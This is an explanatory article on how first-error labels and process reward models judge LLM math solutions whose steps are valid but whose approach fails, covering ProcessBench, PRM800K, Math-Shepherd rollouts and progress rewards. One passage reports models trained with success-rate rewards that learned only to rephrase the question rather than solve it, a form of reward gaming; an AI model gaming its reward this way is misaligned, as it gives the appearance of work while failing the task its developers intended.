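# How first-error labels treat reasoning whose steps are valid but whose approach fails

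## What a first-error label records, and how a solution can fail without a false step

A first-error label gives the position of the earliest incorrect step in a worked solution. Researchers attach such labels mainly to mathematics solutions written by large language models. They use the labels to train other models to check reasoning and to test existing checkers. The practice assumes that a failed solution goes wrong at a particular step. This is often true, as when the model flips a sign or uses a false formula. But a solution can also fail even if every statement in it is true, because the approach could never have worked, a case is missing, or the argument answers a different question from the one in the problem.

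### Traces, steps and labels

A language model that works through a problem writes out a reasoning trace, a sequence of steps that ends in an answer. The steps have no natural boundaries. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), evaluators often split a trace at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step depends on the model's writing habits. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 labelled solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba's Qwen team found that some models used many blank lines and others hardly any, so they had another model divide every solution again into steps of roughly one logical move each.

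The easiest way to judge a trace is with an outcome label, which records only whether the final answer is correct. A program can assign it by comparing the answer with a reference. But a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions with correct final answers and found an erroneous step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share was 18.8% for MATH, which has harder competition problems, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which is at olympiad level.

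Outcome labels also give little information about where a long solution went wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models a trace of H steps as a chain of states and assumes that each step shrinks the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor η, smaller than 1. Let Δ² measure how far apart the two cases are at step t. At most η^(H−t) · Δ² of that difference remains at the end of the trace. Telling a good step t from a bad one by final outcomes alone, with total error at most ε, therefore takes at least (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²) traces. This number grows exponentially with the distance from step t to the end. With η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, a million traces are too few to distinguish good from bad steps more than about 32 steps before the answer.

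Process supervision avoids the problem by giving feedback on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers rate each step of solutions from an OpenAI model as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM) to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The PRM's score for a whole solution is the product of those probabilities. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, still cites PRM800K as a way to measure whether intermediate steps are correct.

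The first-error label is a compressed form of process supervision. In ProcessBench, steps are numbered from 0, and the label is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if no step is wrong. One problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208° in step 1, but the label is 2 because step 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign.

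### Why the labelling stops at the first error

In step 3 of the cosine solution, the model writes that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This is true but useless, because the angle −28° came from a false identity. Whether step 3 counts as correct depends on whether one judges the step alone or as part of the solution. Zheng and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does algebra with the 2 without making a mistake. They call the correctness of such later steps "ambiguous or debatable" and ask annotators for the earliest error only.

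Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error to save labour and to make the comparison between outcome and process supervision cleaner. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is fine. For an incorrect one, both show that at least one mistake exists, and the process label also gives the location of the first. This assumes that every incorrect solution contains a mistaken step; otherwise, an outcome label could not show that one exists.

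Annotators can keep labelling steps after the first error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has rules for doing so. A later step counts as correct if it only restates or organises what came before. If it treats the error as fact and builds on it, it counts as incorrect and inherits the original mistake's type. For example, if a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and then bases its answer on it, both steps are labelled as errors about what is in the recording. Correctness after the first error can therefore be defined, but only by a convention that another team might reasonably set differently. Such a convention doesn't help when no individual step is at fault.

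### Four flaws that belong to the whole solution

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, distinguished whether each deduction is correct from whether the deductions lead towards the conclusion to be proved. They generated small logic puzzles, each with exactly one proof, and had GPT-3 and InstructGPT write out their reasoning in sentences that a parser could convert to formal logic. In one puzzle, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. A model that has reached "Fae is a carnivore" and then writes "Fae is a mammal" has made a valid deduction that does not help. Saparov and He call this a misleading step, because its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not. The models were good at single deductions but bad at choosing which ones to make,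 and a bad choice often led to an unfinished proof and then to a wrong answer. The error rates of these 2022 models are out of date, but the distinction is still in use. Lee and Hockenmaier generalize it to the validity and utility of a step, and stress that neither guarantees the other.

A dead end is a line of valid steps from which the problem cannot be solved without going back. Going back means reasoning from an earlier fact. Valid deduction never removes facts, so after deriving "Fae is a mammal" a model can still use the fact that Fae is a carnivore in the next line. A dead end uses up space and effort, and produces a false step only if the model gives up and guesses. Dead ends are also hard to recognise outside a toy world. Saparov and He could compare each step with the only proof, but a competition problem has many solutions, and a step that departs from the reference solution may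 be the start of another one.

An omission is something a solution needs but does not contain. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, give an example in their instructions for an automatic error-tagger. Alice buys 3,600 acorns for nine times the $6,000 that Bob paid. The sample solution computes $54,000 and then states that the price per acorn is $15, without showing the division. Both figures are right, but the researchers class the solution as an error because they consider the division necessary to the reasoning. A labeling rule can thus make an omission count as a step error, and someone then has to decide which line to mark.

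A solution has a wrong target if it correctly argues for a statement other than the one asked for. A similar failure is to reach a true conclusion that is weaker than the one asked for, such as an upper bound when an exact value is required. The difference matters for labelling because an argument for the wrong target may be irrelevant to the question, while a weaker conclusion follows from the right answer and is often a reasonable intermediate step towards it.

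*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a response fails even though every step is sound. It covers 2,598 responses from three models to questions that require combining several facts from supplied passages. Human annotators judged separately whether the passages and earlier steps supported each step, whether the reasoning pursued what the question asked for, and whether it established the answer the model submitted. In 145 responses, every step was sound but the whole failed: 51 pursued the wrong target, 25 were incomplete, and in 69 the reasoning established the right answer but the model submitted a different one. These 145 are 7.0% of the responses whose steps were all sound, but 46.3% of the responses that failed as a whole. The task was reading comprehension, not mathematics, and the models were small (8 to 32 billion parameters, with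 no extended thinking), so the rates should not be assumed to hold for olympiad proofs from a frontier system.

### A worked example

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3? There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. The 16 multiples of 6 are in both groups, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. Suppose a model writes this instead:

0. 50 are divisible by 2.
1. 33 are divisible by 3.
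2. 50 + 33 = 83.
3. So the answer is 83.

The first-error label is 3 because step 3 makes the first false claim. No step states the earlier decision to add the two counts without correcting for overlap, which is where most teachers would place the mistake. Step 2 is correct arithmetic, and a good solution would also include it before noting that the sum counts 16 integers twice. The failing trace and the good one can be identical word for word through step 2, so an annotator who marks step 2 is inferring a plan from what the model did afterwards.

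The position of the error also depends on phrasing. The instructions that Samineni and colleagues wrote include a very similar problem. Of 200 students, 80 like basketball, 60 like chess, and 40 like both, and the sample solution says that the total who like basketball or chess is 80 + 60 = 140. This is the same mistake as in the counting problem, but here the sum and the false claim about the combined group are on the same line, so the error is at the addition. If the model had written "the number divisible by 2 or 3 is 50 + 33 = 83" in the counting problem, its label would have been 2.

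If the last line is changed to "So at most 83 of them are divisible by 2 or 3", it is true and follows from the earlier steps. The solution then has no false step, but the model has not answered the question. The table compares this ending with some others, on the strict reading that only a false or invalid step counts as an error.

| What the model writes | Flaw | First-error label | Outcome label |
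|---|---|---|---|
| 50; 33; 50 + 33 = 83; so the answer is 83 | Omission (the overlap) | 3 | Wrong |
| 50; 33; 50 + 33 = 83; so at most 83 | Weaker conclusion | −1 | Wrong |
| Multiples of 6 are divisible by both 2 and 3; there are 16 of them | Wrong target | −1 | Wrong |
| The multiples of 2 add up to 2,550; the multiples of 3 add up to 1,683 | Dead end | −1 | Wrong |
| 50; 33; 50 + 33 = 83; 16 are in both groups; 83 − 16 = 67; so the answer is 67 | None | −1 | Correct |

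Three failed solutions and a correct one all get the label −1. If the model appends "so the answer is 16" to the multiples of 6, the label moves to that line because it is false, even though the solution had already failed before it. Labelling schemes can cover such cases with an extra rule, as PRM800K does for final answers, but that rule has to be based on something other than whether the steps are true.

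### The soundness argument

Ordinary deductive logic gives good reason to expect that a wrong answer always comes with a bad step. Suppose that everything the trace takes as given, whether from the problem or from general knowledge, is true. Suppose also that every further step follows from the givens and the earlier steps, meaning that it cannot be false if they are true. If the last of these steps has the form "the answer to this question, as posed, is a", then a is the correct answer.

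If everything a trace takes as given is true and every inference is valid, the answer is right. The opening steps are true because the givens are, and each later step is true because it follows from true steps. This includes the last step, which says that a is the answer. So if the answer is wrong, something the trace took as given is false or some inference is invalid. In the counting trace, the inference to step 3 is invalid. Adding 50 and 33 to get 83 gives the number of integers in the combined group only if the two groups are disjoint, and they are not.

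The argument covers only wrong answers, so the "at most 83" ending is not a counterexample. Its givens are true and its inferences are valid, but no step states an answer to the question. The argument also does not apply to any other trace that stops without giving an answer, even though an outcome label marks both missing and incorrect answers as "wrong".

Lightman and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they chose solutions for their labellers. They picked solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because they took the PRM to be "mistaken about at least one step" in each. This is a clever way to find steps the PRM misjudges if the argument holds, but if a solution can be wrong with every step correct, some of the labelling money is spent looking for errors that don't exist.

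The soundness argument runs from valid steps to a right answer, not the reverse. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an example from synthetic school arithmetic: a problem says to add 7 to one quantity, but the model adds it to another, and because both are 0, every later value is unaffected and the answer is right. Emadi goes further than the soundness argument and writes success as the product of the step validities, with 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, so a right answer would prove that every step was valid. The 51.8% that Zheng and colleagues measured on Omni-MATH shows how far real solutions depart from that equation.

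Chu and colleagues provide the best empirical test of the direction that does hold, and they found almost no exceptions when the argument's conditions were enforced. Before collecting responses for annotation, they had people screen 1,300 questions and removed 434 because the passages did not settle a unique answer or the reference answer was faulty. They then checked the 2,598 responses to the remaining questions for any that were wrong even though annotators had passed them on every count (sound steps, right target, answer established). They found six, which they sent to an adjudicator.

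### Where the conditions fail

Outside such a controlled setting, the conditions fail fairly often. The most common gap is probably a linking step that the model never writes. Models often end with just a boxed number. If the counting trace stops at "50 + 33 = 83" and the model boxes 83, it never writes out the false claim that 83 is the number the question asked for. The annotator has to decide whether a boxed number is an assertion. Chu and colleagues decided that it is not part of the trace. One of their examples asks which of two films, "Please Give" or "Moonstruck", has the director who was born first. The model correctly derives that the director of "Moonstruck" was born earlier but submits "Please Give", and they count every step as sound.

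If the submitted answer counts as a step, it is plainly false and contradicts the line above it, so all 69 responses of this type become ordinary errors in the last step. Answers that an incomplete trace does not support, and answers to a different question, also become bad last steps. Most of the 145 cases are therefore in the category because the submitted answer was not counted as a step. The drawback of counting it is that the label would then point to the last line in nearly every case, which is accurate but gives the reader very little information about what went wrong.

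Misreading the question has a similar result. Suppose the model takes "divisible by 2 or 3" to mean divisible by exactly one of them. It finds 34 even numbers that are not multiples of 3 and 17 odd multiples of 3, and adds them to get 51. Each of these statements is true. If the model has written "we need the numbers divisible by exactly one of 2 and 3", an annotator can mark that sentence as inconsistent with the problem. If the model does not state its interpretation, the error appears only when it gives 51 as the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey distinguishes groundedness, a step's agreement with the question and any supplied evidence, from validity, its relation to earlier steps. A checker that compares each step only with earlier steps cannot catch a misreading. Of the 51 wrong-target responses in the study of multi-passage questions, 47 properly established their submitted answer,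 but for a target other than the one in the question.

Some checks test for something weaker than truth, so a solution can have every step rated correct and still reach a wrong answer. Emadi examined 50 model-written traces for GSM8K problems, each between 23 and 48 steps long, and scored every step automatically. In eight traces, at least 80% of the steps passed but the final answer was wrong. In six of those eight, every step passed. This does not refute the soundness argument, because the automatic score tested only the numerical consistency of intermediate calculations. Emadi explains that it could not catch a mistake in setting up the problem or in extracting the final answer. The counting trace would also pass such a test, since 50 + 33 is 83. Emadi offers the result as an illustration rather than a measurement, which is appropriate for six cases out of fifty and an admittedly imperfect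 score.

Other checks have their own weaknesses. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends explicit, mechanical tests of a trace and lists arithmetic verification among the good ones, but that test is good only for arithmetic. Some of the metrics in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey accept any step that does not contradict earlier steps, so they would accept "So the answer is 83", which contradicts nothing before it. Chu and colleagues tried three standard tools that compare a model's claims with the supplied evidence, setting each to wrongly flag no more than 5% of good responses. The best caught 11.0% of the 145 responses that failed as a whole although their steps were sound, against 40.8% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. A model that judged only whether the trace pursued the question's target did much better on wrong-target cases, catching 66.7% of them.

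Samineni and colleagues trained a small model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, had GPT-4o tag the errors in its traces, and concluded that training improves local coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. That may well be true, but the study needs more caution than its abstract suggests. They counted a trace as coherent only if its final answer was right, so their results cannot include an error-free trace with a wrong answer. GPT-4o's tags were also accurate on only 57.8% of a human-annotated test set.

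Sometimes the solution is correct and the reference answer is wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 incorrect reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a random sample of 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove such faults, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) then found invalid GSM8K questions that the revision had missed. The latter also describes an automatic grader that marks "4.00" wrong when the reference answer is "4". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a GSM8K question with two possible readings, where 107 of 134 models, including every frontier reasoning model, chose the reading that the answer key counts as wrong.

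Even at a rate of one or two per cent, bad references matter here because they are concentrated among solutions with wrong answers and no visible error. Annotators may also feel pressure to find a fault, so a wrong reference could lead them to label a sound step as the first error. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the reference answers, and Zheng and colleagues supplied reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded the few solutions, under 1%, that had wrong answers but in which their annotators found no error.

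Finally, many tasks test the argument rather than the answer. A problem may ask for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. The problem already gives the true conclusion, so reaching it is no evidence that the solution is good. Suppose the model checks n = 1 to 10, finds that the claim holds each time, and stops. Every line is correct, but the solution is not a proof. If the model adds "hence the claim holds for all n", an annotator can mark an invalid inference, even though the claim is true. Without that sentence, the only fault is that the rest of the argument is missing, and there is no natural way to record this with a label that must be either −1 or a step number.

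## Labels that ask whether the right answer can still be reached

One way to label a failed solution that contains no false step is to ask, after each step, whether a solver could still reach the right answer from there. DeepMind researchers included this question in their 2022 annotation rules, along with whether the step was true. Later automatic methods kept the question about reaching the answer but mostly dropped the one about truth.

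### The "major mistake"

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on individual steps, using grade-school problems from GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake". A step had a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step". Every step before the first major mistake got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect".

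The dataset is small by later standards. The researchers sampled three solutions per problem and used only problems that the model's majority vote got wrong. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test. The researchers later discarded about a fifth of the labels because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems. This left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

Pairs of annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Their agreement was much weaker on a separate set of solutions that all had right answers, where they judged whether the reasoning contained any mistake. They agreed on 87% of those, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear-cut mistaken step. If so, annotators probably seldom needed the second half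 of the definition on these problems. Nobody can check this from the labels, because they don't record which half an annotator applied.

They also counted the final answer as the last step of the trace. A solution with a wrong answer therefore always contains an error "by construction", and an annotator who finds no other error can mark the answer itself.

### What it means to undo a step

The second half of the definition can apply to a step that states nothing false. Suppose the model is counting the integers divisible by 2 or 3 and writes "Let us look only at the even numbers". This is a decision, so it is neither true nor false. But the model cannot reach the correct count unless it reverses this decision, so the step is a major mistake.

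True statements are harder to classify. If the model writes that the multiples of 2 add up to 2,550, it has started an approach that can't work, but it can begin counting multiples in the next line without retracting anything. If undoing a step means retracting it, no true statement is ever a major mistake. If it means abandoning the line of thought that the step began, the sum of the multiples is a major mistake, but so is any harmless detour, since the solver has to abandon that too.

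A workable reading lies in between and depends on who is meant to continue the solution. A competent mathematician can continue from any true statement, but a weak model that has started adding up multiples may well go on adding them. The definition doesn't specify a solver, and an annotator with the reference solution open will usually see a way to continue, so most detours should pass.

Some annotators were stricter than this. One marked a blank step before a correct final answer as the first mistake, although Uesato and colleagues considered the solution correct. In an early version of the task, annotators had to rewrite the mistaken step, and they sometimes stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had begun a different, valid approach. An annotator who treats the reference solution as the only route will reject approaches that could still reach the right answer.

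### Replacing the annotator with a model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated the question. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and measure it with a second model, the completer. The completer receives the problem and the solution up to the step, and writes N different endings. A program then compares the final answer a_j of each ending with the reference answer a*. The result is a rollout label, which comes in two versions:

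- soft label = (number of endings with a_j = a*) / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one ending has a_j = a*, and 0 otherwise

The method specifies whose ability counts, namely that of a particular model with N attempts. It also drops the condition "without undoing that step", so a false step gets credit if the model later corrects it and reaches the right answer.

The table applies the method to a version of the counting solution in which every step is true. The success counts are invented and assume a completer that solves the problem in 6 of 8 attempts when it starts with no steps written. The last two columns belong to later proposals.

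| Step | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Soft label ÷ starting rate | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. 50 are divisible by 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1. 33 are divisible by 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. 50 + 33 = 83 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.625 |
| 3. So at most 83 are divisible by 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The first error is at step 3 if it is defined as the first hard label of 0, and at step 2 if the cut-off is a success rate of one half. An annotator who looks only for false or invalid steps would write −1. The answer can still be reached from step 3, since the solver only has to subtract the 16 multiples of 6. Step 3 is labeled 0 because this completer failed to do so in eight attempts.

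Other whole-solution flaws may go undetected. Suppose the model pursues the wrong target and finds that 16 numbers are divisible by both 2 and 3. A completer that still has the question can use the 16 in a correct solution, so the step may score better than the ones before it. A missing case also doesn't lower the score as long as the completer can still add it. If a trace stops before giving an answer, the endings sampled from its last line may supply the correct answer, and every step then gets a hard label of 1 although the trace never gave one. Rollout labels therefore detect only dead ends that the completer fails to leave.

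Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions using a completer with 7 billion parameters, which wrote eight endings for each step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, using one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential", which accurately describe what the labels measure. They reported that this PRM chose better solutions to competition problems than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. However, their PRM had four times as much training data, and its training solutions came from the same kind of model as the solutions it was tested on. These results are dated, but the method is still a standard way to produce step labels.

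### How far the label depends on the completer

To check their labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the human ones 86% of the time with four endings per step, and less often with more endings. Agreement fell because a hard label is 1 if any ending succeeds, so more endings give the completer more chances to recover from a false step. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of endings. For a false step from which the model recovers 5% of the time, this is 34% with 8 endings and 96% with 64. More endings show more accurately whether the completer could ever succeed from a step, but a capable completer nearly always could.

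Guessing has the same effect. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether Fae the cat is herbivorous, a completer that guesses at random gets at least one of eight endings right 99.6% of the time, so the hard label is almost always 1, whatever the step contains.

The label also depends on how strong the completer is. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four completers on the human-labelled solutions of ProcessBench and compared the first error identified by rollouts with the one people had marked. Labels that came too early clustered on problems that the completer seldom solved, where it often failed even from a correct start. Labels came too late when a capable completer repaired the mistake, so the label reached 0 only after further errors had accumulated.

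Their remedy is to divide the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem a quarter of the time both from scratch and after some step, that step gets a label of 1 instead of 0.25. This removes much of the unfair penalty on steps in hard problems. Ding and colleagues apply the correction only near the step where the hard label first falls to 0. The corrected label still measures one model's chances, so a true step that misleads this model still scores badly, as step 2 of the table does.

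### Is a low success rate an error?

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team argue that rollouts measure the wrong thing. A PRM, they say, should judge whether the current step is correct, which is already settled. A model that predicts future success is what reinforcement learning calls a value model. The team had trained PRMs on rollout labels and was disappointed with the results.

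They compared three sources of labels: rollouts, a large language model prompted to check each step, and the human labels of PRM800K. The human labels produced the PRM that was best at finding first errors, with less than a third as much data. Its average ProcessBench score was 56.5, against 46.5 for the model judge and 40.1 for rollouts. The order reversed when the PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions by final answer, although only one point separated the three. This is roughly what one would expect if rollout labels carry information about answers and human labels about steps.

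Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, make the same objection more sharply, arguing that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They used seven completers to produce hard labels for PRM800K solutions, and these labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. A completer with 32 billion parameters did no better than a specialised one with 1.5 billion. Part of the gap could come from differing definitions, since PRM800K has its own rules for steps that lead nowhere, but rare dead ends can't easily explain a gap that large.

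Their repair for recovered errors restores the condition that Math-Shepherd dropped. A language model reads each successful ending and checks whether it reached the right answer by explicitly revising or negating the step in question. If so, the ending counts as a failure for that step. This is very close to testing whether the completer could reach the solution "without undoing that step". For one completer, agreement with the human labels rose from 61% to 71%.

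Xie and colleagues have no comparable test for the opposite mistake, a correct step with a low score. They point out that a later failure is not observable evidence that an earlier step was wrong. For these cases, they overwrite labels that differ strongly from the PRM's predictions, which only helps if the PRM has already learned to recognize correct steps.

Zhang and colleagues deal with both kinds of mistake by discarding data. They keep a solution only if rollouts and the model judge locate the first error at the same step, which leaves about 40% of the original 860,000 solutions. The resulting PRM finds errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. But if all the steps in a solution are true and the completer gets stuck halfway, the judge should find no error while the rollouts will indicate one, so the filter removes the solution. The remaining data therefore contains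 few examples of true but hopeless reasoning, under either label.

They also recommend hard labels over soft ones, and a cut-off at zero, so that a step is labelled wrong only if all eight endings fail. Performance fell steadily as they raised the cut-off, which suggests that a low but positive success rate mostly reflects difficulty. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead trains a PRM directly on soft labels for about 200,000 solutions, on the grounds that a value near 0.5 expresses useful uncertainty.

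A PRM trained on rollouts also needs a different way of scoring a whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But if each score is the chance of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same risk again at every step. Ten correct steps with a success rate of 0.75 each would score about 0.06 (0.75^10), although the chance of success never fell. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score alone worked better for such models. In several published PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step in over 40% of solutions, so the models were largely judging answers.

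### Rewarding the change

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, accept that a step's effect on success is what matters and reject the idea that process rewards should mainly measure correctness. They want to help a model find right answers, and since it may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way, they see no reason to penalize these as such. They object that ordinary rollout labels credit a step for the position it started from, so a poor step in a promising solution can outscore a good step in a difficult one.

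They therefore reward progress, which is the success rate after a step minus the success rate before it. In the table, steps 0 and 1 make no progress, step 2 lowers the success rate by 0.625, and step 3 lowers it by another 0.125. The hard labels put the error at step 3, but most of the drop came at step 2, where the model added the two counts and stopped accounting for the overlap. If a reader has to blame one line of this solution, progress is a better guide than the hard labels.

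The changes in success rate along a trace always add up to the final outcome minus the starting success rate, which here is −0.75. If the completer had some chance at the start and the solution ends in certain failure, at least one step must lower the success rate, even when no step is false. This is useful for training, where the labels should show which choices hurt, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to read the label as an error report.

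Harmless detours get a reward of about zero when steps are rewarded for progress. Setlur and colleagues consider a model that restates the question. A strong completer is as likely to solve the problem after the restatement as before it, so the step makes no progress, even though the completer's success rate is high. When they used a strong completer's success rates directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

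Progress also depends on the completer, called the prover. If the prover is so strong that it always succeeds, or so weak that it never does, its chance of success barely changes after any step, good or bad. The prover therefore needs to be of intermediate strength and suited to the model being trained. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion one. With suitable provers, the reported gain in search accuracy was more than 8% over models that score only complete solutions, though the experiments used systems that are now several generations old. Newer work still uses the idea. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses both rollout and progress rewards as baselines, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests whether a step is wrong by looking at how a reward model's score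 changes across it.

Researchers still use the term "process reward model" for both kinds of model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given everything up to that point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that both definitions are in use and chooses correctness. The two definitions would give opposite labels to a correct step from which a model can't reach the right answer. Rollouts also require a final answer to compare with. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as "anchored to the final target", and a problem that asks for a proof has no final answer that a program can match.

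### Learning about errors from answers alone

Like rollouts, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the correctness of final answers, but it defines an error differently. It counts a step as an error if its conclusion "is false or does not follow from the preceding context". The solution up to any given step is labeled 1 if it contains such an error and 0 if it doesn't, so once the label is 1 it stays 1. A whole solution is wrong if and only if some step in it is wrong. Under this definition, a step that is true and follows from the earlier ones is correct even if the approach is hopeless.

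The training data contain no step labels and no rollouts. The PRM reads a solution once and gives an error probability p_t after each step t. The method combines these into a single probability for the whole solution, and training pushes that number towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. The combination is a weighted average:

P = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

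Steps with a higher error probability get more weight, and the constant α controls how much more. For four steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, P is 0.44 if α = 1 and 0.86 if α = 0.2. As α shrinks, P approaches the largest of the four, which is the weakest-link principle applied strictly. But when Jia and colleagues trained with the plain maximum, the PRM learned to give almost zero everywhere except at the last step. The PRM has the entire solution as input by the last step, so its output there is enough to predict whether the answer is right, and training did not require it to detect the error earlier.

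With the weighted average, their PRM beat the rollout-based methods they compared it with on ProcessBench. On the larger of two base models, it scored 40.2 and the closest competitor scored 38.1. They acknowledge that it still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. The result shows that final answers can yield useful step scores without repeated sampling. It doesn't show whether those scores track logical errors when a solution fails without making one.

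Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the true error labels are the unique best solution to the training problem. The proof assumes that, for any set of error-free beginnings, the probability that one appears in a failed solution is less than some fixed multiple of the probability that one appears in a successful solution. This assumption keeps a correct beginning from being mistaken for an error merely because it often precedes failure. A dead end from which the model never recovers violates the assumption, since it appears in failed solutions and in no successful ones. The proof then doesn't apply, and the answers don't distinguish the dead end from a false step. The PRM may therefore learn to flag both, even though only the false step is an error by definition.

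Unfinished solutions cause a similar problem. If every step is true but the trace never gives an answer, the outcome label is "wrong" even though no step is wrong, a combination the weakest-link principle rules out. Jia and colleagues tested how much the reverse case matters, in which flawed reasoning reaches a right answer. They replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones that kept the label "correct", and the average score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. They left the solutions labelled "incorrect" unchanged, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of error-free solutions among them.

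## PRM800K: valid detours, stalling and the rule for incomplete answers

Human labellers judged each step in PRM800K by reading it, without sampling completions from a model. OpenAI's instructions therefore had to cover true steps that lead nowhere and solutions that stop too soon. Labellers were to accept a step that leads nowhere if it was sensible to try, but mark it as an error if it was obviously the wrong approach. If a solution missed a case, they were to mark the final answer as the error.

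### How OpenAI collected the labels

The problems in PRM800K come from MATH, and the solutions come from a version of GPT-4 trained to write one step per line. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, they left out quality-control items and steps that a labeller could not finish, leaving the usually cited total of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

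Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The answer could help them clear up misunderstandings, while a reference solution might have biased them towards one route. Uesato and colleagues had given their annotators reference solutions, and some annotators stuck to them too closely. To qualify for the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and OpenAI kept testing them afterwards.

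The first phase of labelling produced about 5% of PRM800K. At each step, labellers rated several alternative continuations and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress. Because each of these steps was acceptable on its own, a solution could continue this way until the labeller gave up and moved to the next problem.

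In phase 2 the model wrote the whole solution in advance, and labelling stopped at the first negative step. Every solution now had a last line, which got rid of the endless sequences without anyone having to decide when a solution had stalled for too long. In each of the ten rounds of phase 2, Lightman and colleagues ranked new solutions with their latest PRM, showed labellers mainly the highest-scoring "wrong-answer" solutions, and retrained the PRM on the results. By "wrong-answer" they meant a solution that reaches an incorrect answer, so the selection passed over any solution that never reached an answer. Only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in phase 1.

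### What the three ratings mean

The released data records positive steps as +1, neutral steps as 0 and negative steps as −1. The instructions call these steps "great", "okay" and "bad". In ProcessBench, −1 instead means that no step is wrong.

Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral rating in two ways. In their appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress, and any other step is negative. In the main text, a neutral label "indicates ambiguity" and can go to a step that is subtly misleading or to a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Lee and Hockenmaier follow the main text and explain the label as a way to put off a decision in borderline cases.

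A line that repeats the question is useless, but it is clearly correct, so there is nothing uncertain about it. In one released example, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller gave a neutral label (0) to the opening line, which restates the task, and another to the suggestion to factor both numbers into primes, even though the official solution does the same. A neutral label therefore doesn't show that an approach is poor, and several in a row at the start of a solution may only mean that the model was slow to begin.

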